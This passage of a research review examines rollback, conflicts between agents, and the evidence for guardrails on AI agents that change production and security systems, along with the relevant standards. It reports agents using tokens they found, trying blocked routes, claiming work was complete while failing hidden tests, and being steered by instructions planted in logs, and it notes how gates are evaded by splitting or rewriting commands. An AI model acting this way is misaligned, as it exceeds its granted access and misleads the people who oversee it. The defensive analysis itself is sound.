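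The program treats automation as safer than people, partly because engineers have to fix faulty automation only once, while new employees keep joining. This is less true of agents, which can respond differently to the same input, so they need the software checks that Google applied to people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues agree, and want tools that can't take down production by themselves, whether a person or an agent uses them.

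### Keeping a way back

A change is easiest to reverse when it destroys nothing, such as disabling a firewall rule instead of deleting it. Where deletion is necessary, a delay gives people time to notice a mistake, such as the 48-hour delay Railway added to its API after the PocketOS deletion.

Backups need protection from the agent as well. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) argues that backups in the same account, under the same roles, are a poor last resort because an agent's permissions may cover them too. Snowflake has an interest in this argument because it sells backups that it says nobody can change or delete, including the account's administrator, but the PocketOS case supports it. A SOC can likewise keep copies of its firewall settings and user directory where the agent's credentials don't work.

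A saved copy isn't always enough. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system exactly:

- Someone or something recorded the complete earlier state.
- Whoever has to restore it already has permission to do so without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Teams can easily overlook the permission needed to reverse a change. If an agent may disable accounts but not enable them, an account it disables by mistake stays disabled until an administrator is available. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission to make a change should include permission to reverse it. For security agents, it is safer to give the permission to reverse changes to a separate recovery service, because planted text could otherwise lead an agent to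 release a machine that an analyst wanted isolated.

Restoring an old copy can also erase newer work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved file brought back the original text but deleted the later edits. Merging the versions preserved edits made in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the same problem at Google, where returning a program to an earlier version may remove security fixes added since.

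Suppose an agent adds a bad firewall rule at 9 a.m. and an analyst blocks an attacker's address at 10. If the team restores last night's settings at 11, it removes both the bad rule and the block, which lets the attacker back in. Removing only the bad rule is safer, but it requires a record of each change as well as nightly copies.

Teams should test their undo procedures because documentation can be wrong or incomplete. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented way to undo a git commit (a saved change) failed to restore a merge that had been in progress. Tool labels may also be unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi rated how reversible 536 agent tools were, and their ratings differed from those implied by the tools' labels in 118 of the 481 cases they could compare. Their ratings are only drafts, however, and just 75 of the 148 that Sufi reviewed with AI assistance stayed the same. A SOC can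 get firmer evidence by disabling a test account, re-enabling it and checking that its groups, devices and applications still work.

### Effects that remain after a rollback

*Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that people can fully reverse from those they can only compensate for, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken notification. Other actions are irreversible, and the paper warns against interfaces that falsely suggest an action can be completely undone.

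Reversing a security change restores the setting but may not undo its effects. If an agent opens a firewall port by mistake, closing it doesn't recover copies of customer records taken while it was open. If an agent isolates the server that collects security logs, reconnecting it an hour later doesn't by itself recover the logs it missed. Some machines may have kept their logs and can send them later, but that is too late for analysts to stop an attack that succeeded during that hour.

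After a rollback, the team therefore has to investigate the period when the wrong change was active. This means looking for unfamiliar connections and large transfers in the case of the open port, and rerunning the detection rules on any late-arriving logs for the isolated log server. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the state before any destructive action. It also recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions outside the organization's own systems, because restoring a saved state can't undo them.

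### Agents that undo their own failed repairs

Few agents can reverse their own actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that reversing effects on outside systems is rarer still. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that can reverse many of its changes to cloud software. It repairs outages and doesn't do security operations. Separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo the repair if it fails. Each attempt works like this:

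1. The system records the current state and locks out other agents that could make changes.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. The system refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.
3. The system calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
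4. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try another plan.

The score may rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, it rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine, then falls to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and the score rises from 15 to 30, so the system restores the earlier state.

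Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 simulated outages and then removed parts of the design:

| Version | Outages repaired, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little until the system could undo failed attempts, probably because each failure left a worse starting point for the next. The best competing agent repaired six. But 13 is a small number, and the test used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models would probably get more repairs right the first time, which would make undo less important to the success rate.

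STRATUS also repaired 9 of 18 outages in a second set of tests, but those results are less convincing. In eight of the problems, it took advantage of the simulated fault disappearing when the affected program restarted, whereas real faults often come back. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, finds that the evidence for practices such as agent rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

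Chen and colleagues prove that an attempt never leaves severity above its starting level, but only if every undo is exact and no other agent makes changes. They acknowledge that exact undo isn't always possible. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt, when users may face a worse outage than the original one.

A security agent would need a different severity score from STRATUS's. Switching off a detection rule would reduce the number of alerts, so STRATUS's score could improve while the attack continued. A better score would include whether the suspicious activity had stopped and whether all sensors were still reporting.

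### When two agents' changes conflict

STRATUS avoids conflicts by letting only one agent make changes at a time, but a large company may have security, patching and repair agents from different vendors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, give the example of one agent trying to delete a virtual machine while another tries to delete it and build a replacement. If the second agent finishes first, the first may keep retrying until it deletes the replacement. The result depends on timing, and neither agent detects that the other had a different goal.

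Something similar could happen during an attack. A security agent isolates an infected server, and a repair agent treats the server as failed and rebuilds it from a backup. Although each agent has done its own job correctly, the rebuild may destroy evidence and put a server with the same weakness back online.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a less obvious conflict on a live Kubernetes cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of a program, and another had to make a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent made its list before the copy existed, and the second copied the service before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version because each agent had relied on out-of-date information. Giving the agents separate systems to change would not have prevented this, because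 they never changed the same one.

Lyu and colleagues compared several ways of handling conflicts between agents, using ten sets of tasks designed to cause them. Agents without coordination succeeded in only 13% of trials. Locks made agents wait for each other, so they finished only 4% faster than agents working one at a time. Restarting an agent after a conflict was slower than working one at a time. CoAgent instead notifies an agent when another has changed something it relied on, and the agent decides which of its steps to redo. If changes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent reverses them with undo commands it recorded in advance, then reapplies them. CoAgent was 40% faster than working one at a time, and its success rate was within 5% of that method's.

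CoAgent relies on the agents' judgement, and in a test with an inexpensive model, they misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials. *CoAgent* doesn't test agents that have read planted text. For high-risk security changes, waiting for a lock may be worth the delay. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) adds that after a conflict, the system has to reconsider the conflicting changes and every decision based on the outdated information. If an agent cleared three laptops because it believed a server was clean, someone has to check those laptops again when the server turns out to be infected.

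Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a system that checks for conflicts before a change reaches the cloud provider. It records who is changing what and why, and uses reservations for limited resources. A company could use such reservations to address the problem that KedgeFlow's single-use approvals leave open, in which two people each approve taking a different domain controller offline. If the company has three controllers and needs two running, it would create one reservation for taking a controller out of service. The first agent to claim it could proceed, and the second would have to wait until that controller was back. This works only if every agent and administrator uses the same system. So far, Li and colleagues have only preliminary results, from a sample of requests to Microsoft's cloud.

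## Do built-in guardrails reduce incidents?

Enforced guardrails usually stop the actions their rules describe. It is much less certain whether teams that use them have fewer incidents, and built-in guardrails have the least evidence. Three detailed experiments from 2026 tested a separate gate or operating-system restrictions instead of built-in guardrails, and one of them switched off the vendors' own permission prompts. All three used agents that write code or install software, not security operations agents.

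### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

| Outcome | What it counts | Example with an agent that isolates machines |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | A request that a control refused | The agent asks to isolate a domain controller and the gateway refuses |
| Policy violation | An action that broke a rule and still took effect | The agent isolates a fourth laptop when its limit is three |
| Harmful action | A change that did damage, whether or not a rule allowed it | The agent isolates a healthy server that runs the payroll |
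| Incident with real loss | Damage that cost the organization money, data or working time | The company pays its staff two days late |

The number of blocked attempts is the easiest measure to collect, but it is the weakest evidence of safety. It goes up if the agent behaves worse, someone tightens the rules, or the agent keeps retrying the same request. A blocked action might have been harmless, or another control might have stopped it if the guardrail had not.

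Counting policy violations misses harmful actions that the rules allow. Microsoft's network agents made no unauthorized writes in eight months, but some of their authorized writes could still have been harmful.

The gap matters because many incidents involve a permitted type of action on the wrong target. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs public reports of agents causing problems. Of 72 incidents with real-world harm, 23 came from a wrong target and 21 from authority nobody had checked. A guardrail that checks only the type of action would miss many of the wrong targets. The catalog probably over-represents incidents that people like to write about, so these shares may not hold for ordinary mistakes inside companies.

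Most of the harm in that catalog involved no attacker, which limits how much input filters can help. These filters screen text for planted instructions before an agent reads it, and they may not do that well. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reports that in an April test, cloud providers' input filters missed nearly all the hostile instructions in logs.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence would come from a trial comparing the number of incidents in teams given a guardrail with the number in similar teams without one. The available studies use weaker designs.

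A laboratory test can show that a control caused a difference, because the researcher can hold everything else constant, but the tasks are artificial and the agent's mistakes do no harm. Production records cover real work and real losses, but without a comparison group nobody can tell what would have happened without the control. Surveys are weaker evidence than either of whether a control works, because they collect what people remember or suspect and can show only that two things occur together.

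Anthropic's experiment was a good comparison of human and automated reviewers, but it did not measure incidents because none of the dangerous commands ran.

### A written rules file and an enforced gate

Many teams give their coding agent a file of written rules and treat that file as a control. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word file of this kind on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and archived the analysis code before the experiment, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward.

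All four agents worked on small software projects, which Dhuri graded with tests that the agents couldn't read. Three of them also faced four boundaries:

- a service that refuses a request, next to an older route that would do the job but is marked "do not use"
- an expired access token, next to a more powerful one in an unrelated file and a destructive administrator's command
- a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address
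- a note recommending a software package that doesn't exist

At the first three boundaries, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate, which used no AI, compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, blocked any match and logged the attempt.

With the gate in place, the agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode made all five attempts. The gate blocked every one, refusing 11 requests, seven of them from a single run.

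Those results support a gate's reliability only for requests that somebody can list in advance. Dhuri built each boundary and knew exactly which requests to forbid. A SOC can list "delete the firewall's configuration", but it can't list every laptop that an agent might wrongly isolate.

Dhuri also meant the experiment to measure whether the rules file changes what agents do at a boundary. He planned to run the agents with and without the file, first without the gate and then behind it. An error in the script applied the gate to all those runs at the first three boundaries. As a result, the experiment doesn't show how often these agents would have crossed without the gate, which is the baseline needed to calculate a reduction.

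The only ungated runs at those boundaries used a neutral file of similar length, with no rules that Dhuri could check. In 7 of those 45 runs, a forbidden request reached the mock service. The service itself refused the requests in three of those seven. This suggests that the gate stopped some forbidden requests, but the ungated runs used a different file and took place later, so they are a poor substitute for the missing comparison.

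The samples would have been too small even without the error. Each condition had 15 runs at each boundary, and zero crossings in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The difference between three attempts and two is no evidence about the file's effect. One result hints that written rules can matter. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found. In the five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, but in one of them OpenCode tried to use one and the gate blocked it.

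The file also lowered Codex CLI's pass rate on the hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One rule in the file required callers to supply a unique key for any operation that might be repeated, such as a payment. Codex CLI applied this to operations where the task hadn't asked for a key, so the hidden tests, which never sent one, failed. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI passed its own tests and reported that the task was complete, but failed more than half of the hidden tests.

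Dhuri considers this reading of the rule defensible, since the file also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation. But agents can interpret the same rule differently, which is a problem for anyone relying on written rules. If a SOC tells its agents to "confirm the owner before isolating a machine", one agent might check a database while another refuses to isolate the machine until someone confirms by phone.

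### How many approvals a gate costs

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, tested a gate made by their own company, Pheo. The gate checks commands that an agent is about to run after installing a "skill", a downloadable package of instructions. They chose skills that all of a public registry's scanners had cleared, but whose instructions included something many companies forbid, usually downloading code from the internet and running it immediately.

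An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 was told to install each skill and confirm that it worked. Commands that the gate allowed ran in a disposable container. The agent issued commands for 53 skills and tried a forbidden action for 23 of them. The gate stopped all 23, but with so few cases, the true rate at which it blocks forbidden actions could still be as low as 85%.

The result shows that the gate enforced a policy, but not that it prevented 23 incidents. The researchers hand-checked 100 skills from a larger group that had been cleared but that the detector flagged for forbidden instructions. The detector was right about 92, and none of those showed any sign of malicious intent. Most were ordinary installers, so many of the 23 blocked commands would probably have installed legitimate software.

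That test also included no attempts to get past the gate. In a separate test, Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands without changing their effect. The gate detected an average of 52% across the rewriting methods, but it detected none when the action was split over several commands.

Their figures on how often the gate interrupts operators are more useful. It interrupted the operator 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill, and 145 of those were for ordinary shell commands. An operator who lets ordinary commands run unattended would face only 25 interruptions, about one for every two skills. The question is how much evidence the operator needs before doing that.

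The proposed answer is a number of approvals in a row with no rejection:

(1 − tolerated failure rate)^N = 0.05

N is the number of clean approvals needed for 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than the tolerated rate. Taneja and Weber suggest tolerating 5% for shell commands, which requires 59 clean approvals, and 2% for changes to business software, which requires 149. The gate's default is 10, which gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than 25.9%.

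Each rejection resets the count to zero, so the expected total is much higher, at 392 approvals for shell commands and 965 for business software. These totals apply to an agent that fails at exactly the tolerated rate. By the same formula, an agent that fails 1% of the time would need about 81 approvals for shell commands, and one that never fails would need 59.

The resets also weaken the promised confidence. An agent that fails 5% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting 59 clean approvals on its first try, but it can keep trying until it succeeds, which takes 392 approval requests on average. A clean record also depends on the reviewer. If a reviewer notices only one dangerous command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, a bad agent can build a clean record quickly.

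Many security actions happen too rarely for an agent to earn autonomy this way. An agent that requests two isolations a week would need about seven months to collect 59 approvals, even with a perfect record. The gate always requires approval for the most serious actions, such as changing access rights or deleting data.

### What strict permissions cost in failed work

A guardrail that makes an agent fail at its job can cause harm too, for instance by leaving an intruder connected. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how restrictions affect performance. They gave 12 coding agents 89 technical tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction:

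- **Open:** administrator's rights and unrestricted internet access
- **Ordinary user:** no administrator's rights
- **Strict:** approved network destinations only, most of the file system read-only, and no way to gain extra rights

The operating system enforced the limits, so an agent discovered them only when an action failed.

Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by 16% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate and the largest increase in cost. Seven tasks were impossible under the policy because they required something it forbids. Excluding those tasks, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

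The agents rarely gave up. About 59% of the additional failures were tasks that ran out of time, and 37% were wrong solutions. In the two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it. During an attack, a security agent that behaved this way could spend several minutes looking for another route to a blocked database when it should be telling an analyst. A SOC could set a short time limit after a refusal and pass the case to a person when the time runs out.

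*AgentGuard* (2026) found the opposite reaction in a coding agent with guardrails learned from earlier mistakes. In 55 of 300 runs, the agent left some legitimate work undone. The remaining challenge was getting it to continue safely after a block instead of abandoning work it could still do.

A team can predict some of this drop in task success before it deploys an agent. Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task's published solution still worked under the strict policy. When it did, average success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. When the policy blocked the published solution but another solution existed, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A SOC could similarly run its existing playbooks with the permissions it plans to give the agent. The agent would probably have difficulty with the jobs whose playbooks break.

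The experiment did not test whether the restrictions improve security, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. It does show that counts of blocked actions can be misleading. About a third of the strict-policy runs with complete records included at least one blocked action, although the agents were only doing benchmark exercises. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged more than ten refusals each.

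### Do a check's alarms track real failures?

A useful guardrail has to stop bad actions more often than good ones. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, measures this with a simple subtraction:

separation = share of bad cases flagged − share of good cases flagged

A perfect check scores 1, and a check that flags good and bad cases equally often scores 0. Consider two invented guardrails, each tested on 50 wrong isolations and 500 correct ones:

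| Guardrail | Wrong isolations stopped | Correct isolations stopped | Total stopped | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 330 | 0 |
| B | 20 of 50 (40%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 45 | 0.35 |

Guardrail A is no better than blocking 60% of requests at random, though the 330 actions it stopped would look impressive in a monthly report. Guardrail B does help identify which isolations are wrong, but more than half of its alarms are false, so a team would do better to use it to send requests to an analyst than to block them outright.

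Xu applied the measure to 13 automatic checks in a working AI system that builds interactive web content. A build counted as broken if an AI judge rejected it or a user complained. Only two of the 13 checks separated broken builds from acceptable ones after a correction for multiple tests. The better one, which looked for script errors, flagged 27% of broken builds and 5% of acceptable ones, a separation of 0.22. Another check flagged 174 of 175 broken builds and all 175 acceptable ones. Three never flagged anything, including two designed to detect blank screens. In a separate set of screenshots labeled by people, the blank-screen detector found none of the 90 blank ones.

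The system also skipped its live checks on builds it classified as unsafe to test, and it recorded each skipped check as a pass. Across four sets of tests, this happened with 144 of 895 broken builds but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. No live check, however well designed, could therefore catch more than about 84% of broken builds.

A SOC could make the same mistake. Suppose a guardrail checks a database to see how many people depend on a server before the agent may isolate it. During an attack, that database may be offline. If the guardrail records "no problem found" when it couldn't run, the log will show an approved isolation and nobody will notice that the check didn't happen. The log needs three possible results: flagged, passed and did not run.

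A SOC can calculate the separation for its own guardrail by having analysts judge a sample of the agent's requests without knowing what the guardrail decided. The sample has to include requests the guardrail allowed, so that analysts can count the bad ones it missed. A weakness of Xu's labels is that they rely partly on the AI judge and on users bothering to complain.

### Before-and-after counts

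*AIR* (2026) comes closer to counting incidents. Its system writes a guardrail rule after an agent causes an incident and applies it in later runs. The study reports that incidents fell from 67 in the first round to 5 in the second and 2 in the third for an embodied agent (one that acts in a physical or simulated environment), and from 8 to 1 to 0 for an agent that operates a computer.

This is good evidence that specific rules can stop specific mistakes from recurring. But the agents repeated the same sampled tasks in each round, so the system tested its rules on the same tasks that had prompted it to write them. The attacks a company faces will vary more than that from month to month.

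Incident counts from a real SOC before and after it installed a guardrail would be more relevant but hard to interpret. Teams often buy new controls after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably be better anyway. The vendor may also have updated the model between the two periods. The figures that CrowdStrike and Google advertise for their agents measure accuracy and speed, not incidents.

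### Saviynt's survey of security leaders

Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* covers 235 chief information security officers, chief information officers and other senior security leaders at large companies in the United States and Britain. Saviynt sells software that manages who and what can access a company's systems, so it benefits when customers worry about AI access.

In the survey, 47% of respondents had seen AI agents behave in an unintended or unauthorized way, and 33% had experienced a security incident or a contained near miss in the past year. The questions also covered assistants and other applications built on language models.

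The 33% figure is almost useless for judging guardrails because it combines incidents with near misses. If a guardrail stops an agent from deleting a database, the guardrail has worked, but the survey would count that near miss the same way as an incident in which the agent deleted the database.

The figure is also unreliable as a baseline, because 95% of respondents doubted that they could detect or contain misuse. Some of the companies that reported no incident may have missed one. Saviynt also doesn't compare companies that have guardrails with those that don't. The 86% it reports as not enforcing access policies for AI includes 36% with partial or limited policies and 8% who didn't know.

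### Teleport's comparison of broad and narrow access

In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 76% of organizations that gave AI systems more access than the systems needed reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to the task. Teleport, which sells access controls for infrastructure, commissioned a research firm to interview 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025.

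Teleport presents the link between over-privileged AI systems and incidents as cause and effect. In a press release, Teleport (2026) says that over-privileged AI systems "drive" incident rates 4.5 times higher. Pitts (2026) writes in the blog post *2026 Research* that least privilege can reduce incident rates by up to the same factor.

The 76% and 17% incident rates appear to include suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. Overall, 35% of respondents had a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one, or 59% in total. Teleport doesn't give the size of the two groups, but the rates average 59% only if about 71% of organizations were in the broad-access group. That fits with the 70% who said their AI had more access than a person in the same role would get. If the rates covered only confirmed incidents, the broad-access group would have to be about 30% of the sample.

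On this estimate, the groups contained about 146 and 59 organizations. The difference between their incident rates is too large to be chance. But if every suspected incident were in the broad-access group, that group's rate of confirmed incidents would be about 42%, and the ratio between the two groups' rates would fall from 4.5 to about 2.5.

The respondents also judged their own access levels, and an incident can change that judgement. A manager whose agent has just deleted a database is likely to say it had too much access, while a manager with an identical setup and no incident may consider the access appropriate. The incident would then have caused the answer about access, rather than the access causing the incident.

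Differences in detection could also widen the gap. A company that rarely examines what its AI does may sincerely report that access is appropriate and that nothing has gone wrong. Other biases shrink the gap. If companies restrict their AI's access after an incident, some past incidents will be counted in the narrow-access group, making least privilege look less effective than it is.

The most likely rival explanation is that some companies use AI more. An organization whose agents make 1,000 changes a day has more chances for an incident than one with a single chatbot, and it has probably granted more access too. Teleport's other results support this explanation. Organizations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Confidence itself is unlikely to cause incidents, but confident organizations may use AI more. Financial services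 companies had a rate of 84% and retailers 40%, a gap Teleport attributes mainly to the financial companies being further ahead in adopting AI. Teleport calls access the best predictor of incidents but publishes no analysis that adjusts for industry, confidence and amount of use together.

The PocketOS deletion is a good reason to think that least privilege reduces harm. The survey adds little evidence, and the factor of 4.5 isn't a sound estimate of what a company would gain from adopting least privilege.

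### Testing guardrails with a staggered trial

A fair trial doesn't have to leave some teams unprotected indefinitely. Every team can receive the guardrail eventually, with a lottery deciding the order. A trial lasting five quarters might look like this:

| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | On | On | On | On |
| B | Off | Off | On | On | On |
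| C | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| D | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

"Off" means the team keeps its existing controls while the new guardrail only records what it would have blocked. Logging is then the same in both conditions, so the guardrail can't appear to cause incidents by making them easier to detect. In each of quarters 2 to 4, researchers compare teams that have the guardrail with teams still waiting for it. A new model or a wave of attacks in that quarter should affect both groups.

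The trial needs a few more safeguards:

- The researchers define an incident and publish their analysis plan before the trial starts.
- A panel that doesn't know whether the guardrail was on decides what counts as an incident.
- The panel also counts harm from blocked responses, such as an intruder who stayed connected because the guardrail refused an isolation.
- The researchers record how many changes each agent made, because a guardrail might reduce incidents only by making people use the agent less.

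The main difficulty is size. Suppose that 2% of teams have an incident with real loss each year and a guardrail cuts this to 1%. The standard formula for comparing two groups gives the number of teams needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.02 × 0.98) + (0.01 × 0.99)] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to the usual 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, known as 80% power. With 2,300 teams in each group for a year, researchers would expect about 46 teams in one group and 23 in the other to have an incident.

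The number depends heavily on how common the outcome is and how much the guardrail changes it:

| Yearly rate without the guardrail | Yearly rate with it | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 2% | 0.4% | About 720 |
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |

The 2% rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often security operations agents cause losses. The calculation also assumes two separate groups followed for a year. A staggered trial observes each team in both conditions, which can reduce the number of teams needed, but teams that share a vendor may all suffer from the same faulty update, which increases it.

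If narrower access really cut the share of organizations with an incident from 76% to 17%, the gap in Teleport's survey, a trial with about a dozen organizations in each group would probably be enough to detect the effect. The trial would have to last long enough for incidents to occur at those rates.

To detect smaller effects, researchers could use harmful actions as the main outcome, because they are more common than incidents with real loss. The panel would then have to judge many more cases, including isolations that inconvenienced one person for ten minutes.

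Few organizations besides the large vendors have enough customers to run the bigger trials. Vendors often release new features to some customers before others, so choosing the order by lottery would add little cost. Because vendors have a financial interest in the result, the panel and the analysis should be independent of them.

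## What do standards and regulators ask for, and who is accountable?

Most guidance written specifically for AI agents is voluntary. The binding rules for an agent's firewall and account changes are mainly older change-control rules, which apply whether a person, a script or an agent makes the change. Some of these rules are laws, and others are contract terms. A company that breaks a contract term risks penalties or losing a business relationship, but not prosecution.

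### Change-control rules that already apply

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies by contract. Card companies and the banks that process merchants' payments require it of businesses that store, process or transmit card data. It also covers systems that could affect the security of that data, such as a payment system's firewall.

Under version 4.0.1, every change to such a firewall's configuration has to go through the company's change-control process. Suppose an agent blocks 203.0.113.45, the address that was guessing passwords in the earlier firewall example. The company could meet the main requirements like this:

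| Requirement | What the agent's record could contain |
|---|---|
| A description of the change and the reason for it | The exact firewall rule and the alert number |
| The effect on security | A simulation of the traffic the rule would stop |
| Approval by an authorized party | The name of the analyst who approved it |
| A test that the change doesn't weaken security | A check that the rule hasn't opened another path |
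| A way to return to a secure state | The command that removes the rule, and who may run it |

Account changes in this environment need approval too. The company has to log who changed what and when, and keep the logs for 12 months.

Approval is the hardest requirement to meet at 3 a.m. The standard doesn't specify whether pre-authorized containment counts as approval. A signed rule that sets the limits of that containment would at least give the company something to show its assessor. The company would find it much harder to defend letting an agent approve its own change.

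EU law places a similar duty on financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (unrelated to the DORA research program) has applied since January 2025 and requires firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems, including security settings. The detailed rules provide for approving emergency changes after the firm has made them, which suits fast containment. They also require the function that approves a change to be independent of the one that requests and makes it, so an agent that isolates a server shouldn't also approve the isolation.

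None of these rules was written with agents in mind. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems*, David Soto, security chief at the security company Trellix, said governments should amend existing rules to explain how those rules apply when an agent does the work. He described the US government's efforts so far as "barely starting".

### When the EU AI Act would apply

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and an ordinary SOC agent probably isn't one. The high-risk list includes safety components used to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and critical digital systems, but the Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only isolates infected computers at a power company would probably fall outside the list. If the agent could also control the equipment that prevents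 a turbine from overheating, the exclusion might not cover it.

The list also includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior. A security agent that scores employees as possible insider threats could be included, especially if managers use the scores in disciplinary decisions.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

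Even then, the Act won't require a person to approve every action. The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The organization using the system has to assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which is a reason to doubt that an approval button alone would be effective oversight.

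### Three OWASP risks that involve write access

In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a voluntary list of risks, three of which relate most directly to write access. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives short definitions that a security team can use to work out which controls it needs.

In goal hijacking, malicious content changes an agent's objective or how it makes decisions. For example, text planted in a log could lead an agent to unblock an attacker's address. The agent may not detect that its goal has changed, so something outside the agent has to compare each write action with the original alert.

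Tool misuse means using a legitimate tool in a harmful way, because of an ambiguous request, excessive permissions or poisoned input. An agent told to "contain the infected department" might isolate every computer in it, including the healthy ones. The remedy is to limit a tool's inputs and the number of changes it can make. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a vendor's summary, also recommends monitoring for sequences of tool calls that each look legitimate but together produce an unauthorized result.

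Identity and privilege abuse occurs when an agent reuses, expands or leaks inherited access. Akto recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource. The PocketOS deletion fits both this category and tool misuse.

OWASP also introduced the principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, because an agent that needs permission to disable accounts doesn't necessarily need to do so without asking.

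OWASP's 2026 governance report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* version 2.01, catalogs published software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports, whereas the 2025 edition cataloged plausible threats, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. In one incident from March 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM, which dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models, was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Zenity's *Inside the OWASP State of Agentic Security & Governance* lists other additions to the report, including an incident tracker and a model for judging how mature an organization's use of agents is.

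The main finding about prompt injection seems to conflict with the *Replication of Agentic Security Events* catalog, in which most of the harm involved no attacker. The difference may come from the kinds of events each source includes. Security flaws and vendors' warnings usually concern something an attacker can exploit, while an agent that deletes the wrong database by itself may never lead to a security warning. A SOC needs controls against both attacks and agents' own mistakes.

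### What NIST and the national cyber agencies recommend

Model-level guardrails, such as training or written instructions, are meant to make the model less likely to request a harmful action. In an August 27 post, NIST's Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argued that agents also need a strong identity foundation. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* reports their position that model-level guardrails alone are not enough for agents that can access production systems. For example, a model's refusal to disable an account can't stop an attacker from disabling it with the agent's stolen token.

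NIST repeated the point in October in its ten principles, which say that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update. The principles separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. They also call for access that an organization can revoke and a tamper-evident record of actions that the agent can't alter. An organization can trace each agent back to whoever launched it.

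The principles come from a NIST project on identifying and authorizing software agents, including those that deploy code to production. NCCoE, the NIST center running the project, has released a summary of the comments it received and is publishing more material on a rolling basis. None of this creates a legal duty, but a customer or insurer could write parts of it into a contract.

The guidance closest to security operations is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on May 1. The agencies tell organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

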